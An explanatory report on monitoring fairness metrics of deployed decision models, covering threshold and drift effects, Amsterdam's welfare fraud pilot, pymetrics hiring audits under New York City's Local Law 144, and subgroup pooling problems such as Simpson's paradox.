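When an operator moves a threshold, each group's rate changes by the share of its members who score between the old value and the new one. Suppose the office hires more investigators and lowers its threshold. If 4% of group A's honest applicants and 11% of group B's score in that range, the groups' false positive rates rise from 10% each to 14% and 21%.

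A fairness metric can also change when the threshold stays fixed but the scores shift. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a system tuned on data eight years older than the data from the live test. A change in the type of X-ray machine doubled the share of women the system would have called back. If new machines went first to clinics that mainly served one group, that group's selection rate could double while the other's stayed the same.

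A threshold can also suit patients on average but not every group. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* applied one threshold to all patients, aiming for a false positive rate of 20%. For the label "no finding", where a false positive means that the model labels an ill patient as healthy, the rate for Black patients was three percentage points above the target in one collection of X-rays and five above it in another. True positive rates generally shifted in the same direction, so the researchers concluded that the model mostly behaved differently across groups, rather than better or worse.

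Correcting a model's error rates before launch does not help if the correction is based on people who don't represent those the model will be used on. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, trained a model on New York police stops to predict who was carrying a weapon, and adjusted it to be fair among the people police had stopped. When they estimated its error rates for the whole city, the disparities returned, and they disadvantaged the groups that police had disproportionately targeted. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) cites a similar problem in lending, where a study found that disparities among approved applicants clearly understated those among all applicants.

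### Bias-reduction algorithms under covariate drift

Some developers try to reduce bias with an algorithm that changes the training data, the training process or the finished model's outputs. In *Is It Still Fair?*, Deho, Bewong and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven of these algorithms keep working when features drift. They combined the algorithms with ordinary models to make 22 versions, which they compared on five datasets using ten fairness metrics. They trained each version on the earliest data, then measured its fairness on data from the same period and from two later periods.

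None of the algorithms stayed both fair and accurate across all the datasets and metrics. On records from one university course, the version with the worst statistical parity gap in the first two periods had the best in the third. One algorithm, which penalises unfairness during training, held up well on bank fraud data, but the groups in that dataset had equal base rates.

Deho and colleagues also measured how far each group's features had drifted, on a scale from 0 to 1. In another course, the difference in drift between the groups rose from 0.15 to 0.20, yet the equalized odds gap of one version fell from 0.07 to 0.05. They conclude that the amount of drift does not correlate with the amount of unfairness, but they also found that gaps tended to be larger when the most important features drifted a lot and by different amounts across groups. An operator could reasonably treat drift in those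 features as a reason to measure the gap, but not as a substitute for measuring it.

The evidence for natural drift is limited. Two of the five datasets had no dates, so Deho and colleagues added artificial drift to them, and the bank data are synthetic records generated from real ones. That leaves two university courses, with 1,427 and 1,246 records. Deho and colleagues also assumed that the link between features and outcomes stayed the same. That link may have changed in 2020, when the pandemic altered how students used the online learning system.

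### Ten years of surgical predictions

Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied fairness drift, a change over time in a deployed system's fairness gap, using records of 1,739,666 surgical cases from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They built three models from the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of an operation. The models follow the structure of a risk calculator that the American College of Surgeons offers to surgeons and patients. They then applied the models to every case from 2014 to 2023 and checked the results each quarter by race (Black and white patients) and sex.

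The study simulated deployment retrospectively. No surgeon saw the predictions, so the predictions could not influence outcomes. In live systems they can, which complicates monitoring. Because the predictions were never used, the study also cannot show whether fairness drift harmed anyone.

The models already had gaps between women and men in the 2013 test data. The readmission model's false positive rate was 11 percentage points lower for women, and its true positive rate was 14 points lower, so it raised fewer false alarms about women but missed a larger share of their readmissions. One would expect this pattern from a single threshold when one group has a lower base rate, as women did for all three outcomes. Women were only 7.6% of the 2013 cases, so some estimates are very uncertain. For pneumonia, the gap in true positive rates was 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to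 34.

Accuracy and calibration worsened over the decade in all three models. The table shows how the accuracy gaps changed in those models and in a second version of each, which Davis and colleagues updated during that period.

| Model | Accuracy gap by race, no updates | Accuracy gap by sex, no updates | Updates | Accuracy gap by sex, with updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | No clear drift | Widened | 2 | Widened less |
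| Readmission | Stable | Widened | 6 | Returned to near its 2013 level |
| Pneumonia | Widened | Widened | 4 | No clear effect |

In the pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between men and women widened while the calibration gap narrowed. Both changes are consistent with predictions deteriorating more for men. The model was already less accurate for men, so the accuracy gap grew. It had been slightly better calibrated for men, but their calibration worsened while women's stayed stable, so the calibration gap shrank. Monitoring only the calibration gap would have made this look like an improvement, although calibration had not improved for either group.

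Davis and colleagues triggered the updates with a monitor that tracked overall calibration, without regard to race or sex. Each update recalibrated the model by adjusting its scores without rebuilding it. When the threshold is fixed, adjusting the scores has much the same effect as moving the threshold, so it can change error rates as well as calibration. Updating the readmission model, for example, restored overall accuracy and calibration but pushed the true positive rate below its starting level.

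Updating had mixed effects on fairness. It improved the pneumonia model for both Black and white patients but did not close the gap that had opened between them. It also improved the model's calibration more for men than for women, which left a larger calibration gap in later years than without updates. Updating made the predictions better for men, even though it would look harmful if judged by the gap alone. Davis and colleagues write in their discussion that updating relieved some of the drift in the model's accuracy gap between men and women, although their own trend test found no clear difference.

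The large dataset and long follow-up make this study strong evidence that fairness gaps can change in either direction after development. The evidence for any single trend is weaker. Davis and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they used a stricter significance threshold than usual but did not correct for the large number of comparisons. They also did not establish which kind of dataset shift caused each change.

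### Telling the effect of an update from a change in people

When a fairness gap changes after a model update, the cause may be the new model, a change in the people it is applied to, or both. An operator can separate the two causes by keeping the old model and running both versions on the same new records. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) makes this comparison with US census data on employment from 29 states. Regular updating reduced the average gap in false positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 percentage points compared with never updating, but the false positive rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points.

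That result also depended on how Ceross and Zhu counted people. When they used the survey's weights, which adjust for how many people each record represents, the same predictions gave a gap 0.5 points larger than the gap without updating.

Updating a model can also help one group and harm another. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) describes a model predicting health insurance that had become less accurate for one subgroup. Switching everyone to a retrained model helped that subgroup but made predictions worse for another. Using the retrained model only for the first subgroup worked about as well for them and left everyone else's predictions unchanged.

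The choice of training data also affects fairness metrics. In *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026) compared four retraining strategies on data from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Their model predicts which weeks will bring repeated episodes of dangerously high blood sugar. They split each of four datasets into six batches by date and retrained the model as new batches arrived. The table gives the average gaps in true positive rates, in percentage points.

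| Retraining strategy | Sex | Age | Caregiver's education | Family income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Latest batch only | 13 | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Random sample of past data | 17 | 13 | 15 | 17 |
| All past data | 16 | 12 | 17 | 17 |

Bilionis and colleagues conclude that retraining on only the latest batch consistently widened disparities, but their averages only partly support this. That strategy produced larger gaps by age, education and income than using older data did, but the smallest gap between the sexes. The differences may also be partly noise, since an average batch contained only about 17 to 30 patients. Even the best model had an average AUROC of only 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

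They also counted how often an update reversed the prediction for the same patient and week. Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next. About 5.4% of patients from lower-income families had more than a fifth of their predictions flip, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income families. Fairness metrics can miss this instability because they compare group totals. If an update removes the flag from ten patients in a group and flags ten similar patients instead, the group's selection rate stays the same.

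## Amsterdam's welfare fraud model: from bias test to live pilot

The city of Amsterdam tested a welfare fraud model for bias, corrected it and tested it again. When the city then tried the model on live applications, the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants reversed. Much of the evidence comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model and its documentation. Data protection law barred the city from sharing applicants' records. The newsroom explains in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that its reporters instead sent tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals for each group.

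The figures therefore rely on the city's own analysis. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign that officials had altered them, but the city could not recreate its original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differed somewhat from those in its bias report.

### What the model was for

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may refer the application to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. The city built a model called Smart Check to make these referrals instead. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and choose them with less bias than caseworkers did.

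Smart Check calculates a risk score from 15 features and flags any application that scores above 0.56. The features include the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, according to *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, published by the Pulitzer Center. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes that could stand in for them.

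The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. City staff had labelled more than half of these "investigation worthy", a judgment the city admitted was open to interpretation. Caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, and a city policy adviser told the reporters that more than half of the investigations into applications found no wrongdoing. These figures imply that caseworkers found a real problem in at most 3.5% of cases. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. The model therefore learned from a group in which problems were many times more common than among the people it would score.

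### The metric the city chose

Lighthouse Reports calls the city's metric the false positive share. It is the number of people the model wrongly flags, divided by everyone in the group:

False positive share = FP / N

It also equals the selection rate times the false discovery rate, or the false positive rate times the share of the group whose applications need no investigation.

The city chose this metric because needless investigations harm people, and it wanted every group to bear an equal share of that harm. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. An operator can also calculate the false positive share from the outcomes of flagged applications alone, whereas the false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were sound.

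The weakness of the false positive share is that its denominator includes people whose applications did warrant investigation. If such people are more common in one group, a smaller proportion of that group is honest, so an equal false positive share means each honest member is more likely to be wrongly flagged.

### The first model

The city ran its first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts then reinvestigated the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In this "pre-pilot" test, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

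The city also checked its caseworkers for bias, which operators rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers' errors showed the opposite bias to the model's, affecting women and Dutch nationals more often.

Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
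| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

Flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, but honest non-Dutch applicants were more likely to be flagged than honest Dutch applicants. The size of this disadvantage also depends on the metric. Non-Dutch applicants had 1.3 times the false positive share of Dutch applicants and 1.7 times the false positive rate. The four-point gap in false positive share, the city's own metric, would fall within the usual ten-point limit on differences, but the ratio of 0.77 would fail the four-fifths rule.

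The city's metric also does not account for the share of applications in each group that needed no investigation. Dividing the false positive share in the table by the false positive rate gives 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had lowered the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.70%, its metric would have shown the two groups as equal. But a non-Dutch applicant whose application needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

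Lighthouse Reports received results for three datasets (the training and test data, the pre-pilot and the pilot) and does not say which one the table describes. The ratio of the two false positive shares, 1.29, matches the 30% reported for the pre-pilot. But the figures also imply that 47% of the Dutch applications and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were investigation worthy, which fits the training and test data much better than ordinary applications. The group sizes also fit the test data better. The smallest group that reproduces all four non-Dutch percentages has 345 people, 61 of them wrongly flagged, which is plausible for a test set held back from 3,400 investigations but low for eleven months of applications in a large city. Whichever dataset it was, the table describes a pool with an unusually high share of problem cases, so its rates are a poor guide to what live applicants would face.

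### What reweighting fixed and what it made worse

The city tried to correct the bias by reweighting its training data, so that some records counted more than others in training. Among investigation-worthy applicants, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals. It did the reverse among the other applicants.

Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the training data were investigation-worthy, compared with 47 of 100 Western applicants. Counting each investigation-worthy non-Western applicant as 0.89 of a record and each other non-Western applicant as 1.16 records lowers the non-Western rate to about 53.5%. Weights of 1.14 for investigation-worthy Western applicants and 0.88 for other Western applicants raise the Western rate to the same level. Nationality and the outcome are then no longer linked in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to raise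 the score for a feature that mainly indicates a foreign background. These weights are illustrative, but the city's adjustments went in the same directions.

After reweighting, the model had almost the same false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants, and the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had largely closed. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city stated in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

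The city had not tried to correct any other gap, and men remained as likely as before to be wrongly flagged. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting increased the difference. The city missed this because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

The gap in the false discovery rate also grew, and the first model's figures show why. If the city had removed enough wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants to equalize the false positive share, while catching the same number of real problems, their false discovery rate would have fallen from 33% to 28%. That rate was already the lower of the two, so the gap would have grown from 6 points to 12.

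The incompatibility theorems allow several fairness gaps to narrow at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another definition".

The first model's own figures provide a counterexample. It caught 44% of the investigation-worthy applications from Dutch people and 59% of those from non-Dutch people. Suppose better information had raised the Dutch figure to 58% without adding any wrong flags, and had also cut the non-Dutch false positive share by two points without missing any more real problems. Every gap in the table would have narrowed:

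| Gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants | First model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 18.5 points | 10.0 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 2.6 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 13.1 points |

An improvement like this requires a model that better distinguishes the two kinds of application. Reweighting adds no new information about applicants, so trade-offs like those Lighthouse Reports found are much more likely.

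### The live pilot

The reweighted model went live in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, but according to the city's own pages, it started in April. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

The gap by nationality had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged a larger share of Dutch than of non-Dutch applicants. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, although the first model had been more likely to wrongly flag men.

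Accounts of the model's overall performance conflict. Lighthouse Reports wrote that the pilot mostly led to more investigations, and that the applications the model flagged were about as likely to warrant one as those caseworkers picked. According to the summary of the final evaluation on openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. The two accounts cannot both be right about the same comparison, because more investigations with the same success rate would mean more false positives.

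The pilot's design makes this hard to resolve. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. The Pulitzer Center's version of the story mentions a human who reviewed each application alongside the model, but the procedure in the Algorithm Register suggests that this review was not independent of the model. An enforcement employee checked the applications that the model had already flagged. The rest went to benefits staff, who could still refer them for investigation. Nobody recorded which applications a caseworker would have chosen without the model.

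The city could therefore compare the pilot only with caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different. If caseworkers had judged a random sample of that summer's applications without seeing the model's flags, the city could have checked whether their choices produced the same gaps.

### Why the gap may have reversed

Lighthouse Reports suspects that the threshold was too low, because false positives had become much more common relative to missed cases. The mix of the training data makes this likely. In a pool where half the cases are investigation worthy, a well-calibrated score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27 to 1. If only 3% of live applications are investigation worthy, and the two groups otherwise look the same as before, those odds shrink to about 0.04 to 1. An application that just crosses the threshold then has about a 4% chance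 of being investigation worthy. The true figure was probably higher, because the honest people in the training data had already looked suspicious enough to investigate, and most honest applicants would score lower. Even so, the error was clearly toward flagging too many people, and a higher threshold would have reduced it.

A low threshold could also have affected the gap between groups, if many Dutch applicants scored just above it. Another possible explanation is that reweighting removed the link between nationality and outcomes only among people whom caseworkers had chosen to investigate. If that link was weaker among applicants in general, the correction would have been too strong and pushed Dutch applicants' scores too high. Kallus and Zhou's model had a similar weakness, because they had adjusted it to be fair only among people the police had stopped.

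But neither the threshold nor the training data was new in the pilot. The reweighted model had been trained on the same investigations before the pre-pilot test, and its false positive shares were nearly equal in that test. Unless the city changed the threshold in between, something else must have changed. The pilot's applicants, who applied more than a year later, may have been different, but the published accounts do not compare the two populations.

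The city also changed how it established outcomes. In the pre-pilot, experts reviewed flagged applications knowing that their conclusions would not affect anyone, whereas staff in the pilot were deciding real cases. In both stages, a false positive was a flagged application that someone judged not worth investigating. If staff in the pilot cleared women and Dutch nationals more readily, those groups would show more false positives even if the model treated everyone the same. The caseworkers' own false positives had also fallen more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, which fits this explanation but does not prove it. The city could have tested it by asking several investigators to judge the same files without knowing the applicant's sex or nationality.

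Finally, the reversal may be partly or wholly due to chance. Neither Lighthouse Reports' article nor the Pulitzer Center's story gives the size of each group in the pilot, so their figures do not allow a direct test. The gap between women and men can still be checked roughly. Suppose the 1,600 applicants were half women and half men, the model flagged 14% of them (twice the caseworkers' rate), and half of the flags were wrong. A 22% difference would then mean about 61 wrongly flagged women and 50 wrongly flagged men. That is a gap of 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −1.1 to 3.9), which could easily have arisen by chance.

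For a 22% difference to exceed sampling error at that confidence level, the model would have had to wrongly flag about 18% of the men and 22% of the women, or about 315 people. If the groups were unequal in size, the shares would have to be even higher. A model with a badly set threshold could make that many mistakes, but it would then have wrongly flagged far more people than caseworkers flagged in total.

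The reversal by nationality is harder to assess, because neither account gives the size of the gap in the pilot. The earlier gap was uncertain too. If the non-Dutch group in the first model's table had 345 people, its false positive share of 17.68% has a margin of error of about four points, as large as the gap. A group twice that size would also fit the percentages and would have a margin of about three points. The reversal depends on both uncertain gaps, so it is less certain than either. Testing it properly requires the pilot's confusion matrices, which Lighthouse Reports has published with its code.

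According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's evaluators similarly could not determine from their bias analysis whether the model had a discriminatory effect. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, decided in November 2023 to stop, because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. The council agreed the following April, and the referrals went back to caseworkers. The city had already found that caseworkers' errors fell more often on women and Dutch nationals.

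## Which decisions and which groups to count together

Amsterdam ran one model on one kind of application, so it could compute each group's rate over every decision the model made. An operator whose system screens people for many jobs or employers must first choose which decisions to pool, because pooling can hide a gap between groups, create one or reverse it.

### How pooling can reverse a gap

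Suppose a company uses a screening system to recommend applicants for finance jobs and warehouse jobs.

| Applicants recommended | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 360 of 900 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Warehouse | 80 of 100 (80%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Both jobs pooled | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | 1.27 |

Group B fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs. In the pooled figures it leads by 12 percentage points, and group A fails the rule instead, because 44 / 56 is 0.79. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because each pooled rate is an average weighted by where the group's members applied:

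Group A: 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 80% = 44%

Group B: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 60% = 56%

Most of group B applied for warehouse work, where the system recommends most people. If both groups had split their applications evenly between the two jobs, the pooled rates would have been 60% for group A and 40% for group B.

Pooling can also produce a gap between groups that exists in neither job. If the system recommended 20% of all finance applicants and 60% of all warehouse applicants, regardless of group, the pooled rates would be 24% for group A and 56% for group B. An operator who saw only the pooled rates would look for a nonexistent fault in how the system scores people.

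The pooled figure is still useful when the company itself decides which job to consider each person for, because it may be steering group B towards the warehouse, and a comparison within each job would miss that. When applicants choose for themselves, the comparison within each job is the better guide to how the system treats them.

### Four million applications screened by one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can be missed when results from a deployed system are pooled. The data cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics, between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics' data agreement with the researchers let it remove confidential information but not veto the research.

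Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who score above 0.5, on average 58.2% of those who apply for a position. Pymetrics aims to remove bias from each model before clients use it. Outside researchers it funded inspected seven models and found that pymetrics had constrained them in training to avoid adverse impact.

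The pooled data showed no adverse impact. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio (a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group) was 0.90.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, since US guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They counted a position as showing adverse impact only if it failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was too large to put down to chance, which they judged with a z-test:

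z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and n₁ are the selection rate and number of applicants for the most selected group, s₂ and n₂ are those for the group of interest, and p is the selection rate for the two groups combined. The difference counts as significant if z is at least 1.96. In the finance job above, z is 0.20 / 0.051, or 3.9. With the same rates but only 90 applicants from group A and 10 from group B, z would be 1.2, and the difference would not be significant.

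Testing hundreds of positions produces some false alarms, so Bommasani and colleagues also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter cut-off that limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. They left out positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported their race.

Of the 772 positions that qualified for testing for Black applicants, 136 showed adverse impact before the correction and 82 (10.62%) did after it. For Asian applicants, 47 of 883 positions (5.32%) showed adverse impact after the correction. Bommasani and colleagues note that the uncorrected counts may matter just as much for enforcement, because a regulator can investigate any employer whose position fails the basic test.

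The positions with adverse impact received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.70% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary of their own study, gives 26% as the share of applicants, but it is the share of applications.) If all groups had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

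Even pooling similar jobs hid most of the problem. The table gives the results for Black applicants in several occupational groups.

| Occupational group | Impact ratio for the whole group | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 14.7% |
| Business and financial operations | 0.83 | 115 | 13.9% |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 16.7% |
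| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 8 | 25.0% |
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 3.1% |
| All positions tested | 0.84 | 772 | 10.6% |

Only architecture and engineering fails the four-fifths rule as a group. The ratio in the bottom row is lower than the 0.90 from the pooled rates, apparently because it averages the ratios of individual positions, each measured against the group that did best in that position.

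Stanford HAI explains the contrast with a hypothetical tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Most positions in the paper passed, and the counts suggest that their results outweighed those of the positions that failed. Cancellation seems to have mattered less. Only 4 of 877 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so positions that strongly favoured another group over them were rare.

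### How far the hiring evidence goes

The study does not show why the models still produced these gaps after the vendor had tried to debias them. The applicants may have differed from the people in the vendor's own tests, but Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics developed its models. In an interview with Smith (2026, *Q&A*), co-author Sarah Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. She also said the employees used as training examples probably weren't very diverse, but stressed that the study has no causal evidence for either idea.

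About 62% of applicants did not report belonging to any of the four racial groups. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result, because they missed affected applicants and could not test many smaller positions. That is reasonable for the totals, but the percentages could be wrong in either direction if people who report their race tend to score differently from people who don't.

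Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove that an employer broke the law. An employer may defend a selection method that serves a business need. Bommasani and colleagues could not measure how good the applicants were, how well the models predicted performance, or whether a less discriminatory model was available. Only about 35% of applicants who gave a country gave the US, so in many positions the four-fifths rule is a benchmark rather than a legal standard. The results also come from one vendor, whose games differ from the CV screening other vendors offer.

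Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to a request for comment.

### Following one person across employers

The same records can also be used to follow each applicant across positions. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from any of them. If each position had independently turned down 42% of applicants, the average across all applications, the figure would have been about 3%. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the observed rate exceeded it for every number of applications, a pattern no employer could have detected from its own data.

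Part of the explanation is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer. But some applicants may also have been weaker candidates for every job, which would produce the same pattern. Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this by examining an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US firms. Rejections in that experiment matched what independent decisions would produce. But the experimenters had designed their CVs to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison because it removes one of the main reasons real applicants get the same answer everywhere.

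### What New York City's bias audits count

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 already requires employers to publish figures on systems like this one. It was the first law of its kind in the United States, according to the city Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). The law covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace" human decisions in hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must have assessed the tool within the year before an employer uses it, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, but the law does not set a minimum ratio.

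City guidance allows a vendor to give an auditor historical data from many employers. Bommasani and colleagues read the city's worked example as merging all of it, without separating it by position or even by employer. Merging the data this way suits pymetrics poorly, because each of its models is specific to one employer and one role, according to BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023), an earlier audit of the same product.

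A later BABL AI audit, which the vendor published as part of Harver's *Understanding Your Assessment*, covers applicants from 2024.

| Group | Applicants | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16,908 | 59.0% | 1.00 |
| White | 63,086 | 57.1% | 0.97 |
| Hispanic | 15,030 | 54.2% | 0.92 |
| Asian | 58,958 | 53.9% | 0.91 |

Black applicants had the lowest pooled rate of these four groups in the 2018–2022 data and the highest in 2024. The models may have improved, or Black applicants may have applied more often to positions with high selection rates. The pooled figures are consistent with either explanation, just as group B's 12-point lead in the earlier example was consistent with a lower rate in each job. The audit also excluded 317,513 people of unknown race, about two thirds of the total. Harver tells applicants that the results show its assessments are fair, although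 the auditor states that it did not certify the model as "bias-free".

A yearly audit is also a slow way to monitor an algorithm. BABL AI dated its report 17 July 2025, so employers could rely on it until July 2026, more than 18 months after the last application it covered. Bana recommends that employers regularly check whom their algorithm screens out for each position, because the work probably changes faster than the algorithm.

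Evidence on compliance is limited, partly because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law. In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers. The investigators found audit reports for 18 and the required notices to job applicants for 13. An employer with no audit report may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have concluded that its tool plays only a minor part in decisions. Outsiders cannot tell which, so the violation rate cannot be calculated from these figures.

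In a client alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts more aggressive enforcement by the city's consumer and worker protection agency, which has gained funding, staff and a data analysis division. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

At the federal level, the EEOC plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, the source of both the four-fifths rule and the job-by-job approach. The National Law Review points out that the agency's published agenda states an intention and does not change existing law. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review. Rescission would leave the city's audit requirement in place, but employers would lose the federal guidance on assessing each job separately.

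### Groups within groups

Operators face the same problem when they pool people. Suppose a system considers 100 women and 100 men from each of two ethnic groups and recommends them at these rates:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Men | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A monitor that compares women with men, and group A with group B, could report perfect statistical parity even if women in group B are only a quarter as likely to get a recommendation as women in group A. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) names this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can arise unintentionally, because correcting a model for sex and ethnicity separately does not constrain how it treats combinations of the two.

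Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, a subgroup can require a yes, require a no or ignore each one, which gives 3¹⁰ − 1, or 59,048 subgroups. Most would contain too few people for a reliable rate. Kearns and colleagues instead measure each subgroup's gap in proportion to its size. For statistical parity, the measure is

share of the population in the subgroup × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate|

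For women in group B, this is 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 percentage points. The auditor searches for the subgroup with the largest value. Kearns and colleagues proved that no efficient method can be expected to find that subgroup in the worst case, even among subgroups with simple definitions, so practical audits use heuristics that could miss it.

Weighting by size also has an ethical drawback. A subgroup that makes up 1% of the population and has the same 30-point gap would score only 0.3 points, so a monitor with a limit of one point would not flag it. Local Law 144 similarly lets auditors omit the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In Harver's 2024 figures, people of two or more races had the lowest selection rate of any racial group, at 52.7%, but made up only 1.6% of those who reported their race. The audit therefore omits their ratio, which would have been 0.89,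 well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

The hiring study shows what an operator might see after dividing the groups further.

| Group | Tested positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Black applicants | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Black women | 8.5% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 9.7% | 35.4% |
| Asian applicants | 5.3% | 14.7% |
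| Asian women | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Asian men | 5.2% | 19.5% |

A monitor that tracked only sex would have found almost none of the disparities, most of which appear when applicants are grouped by race. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the disparities within each racial group were similar for women and men. The share of applications that went to positions with adverse impact rises from 25.9% for Black applicants to 43.8% for Black women, but this increase may partly reflect how the groups were divided. Dividing the data by both race and sex creates more and smaller groups, and the best-off of many small groups tends to have a higher selection rate than the best-off of a few large ones. Each group is therefore compared with a higher rate, and a few large positions that narrowly passed before may now fail. The 56 positions with adverse impact against Black women received about 530 applications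 from Black women on average, so each position that fails changes the total considerably.

### The model's output and the final decision

Every figure from the hiring study describes the model's recommendations. Bommasani and colleagues did not know whom the employers hired. They count applicants the model did not recommend as rejected, because an average position drew 2,404 applications and nobody could read them all.

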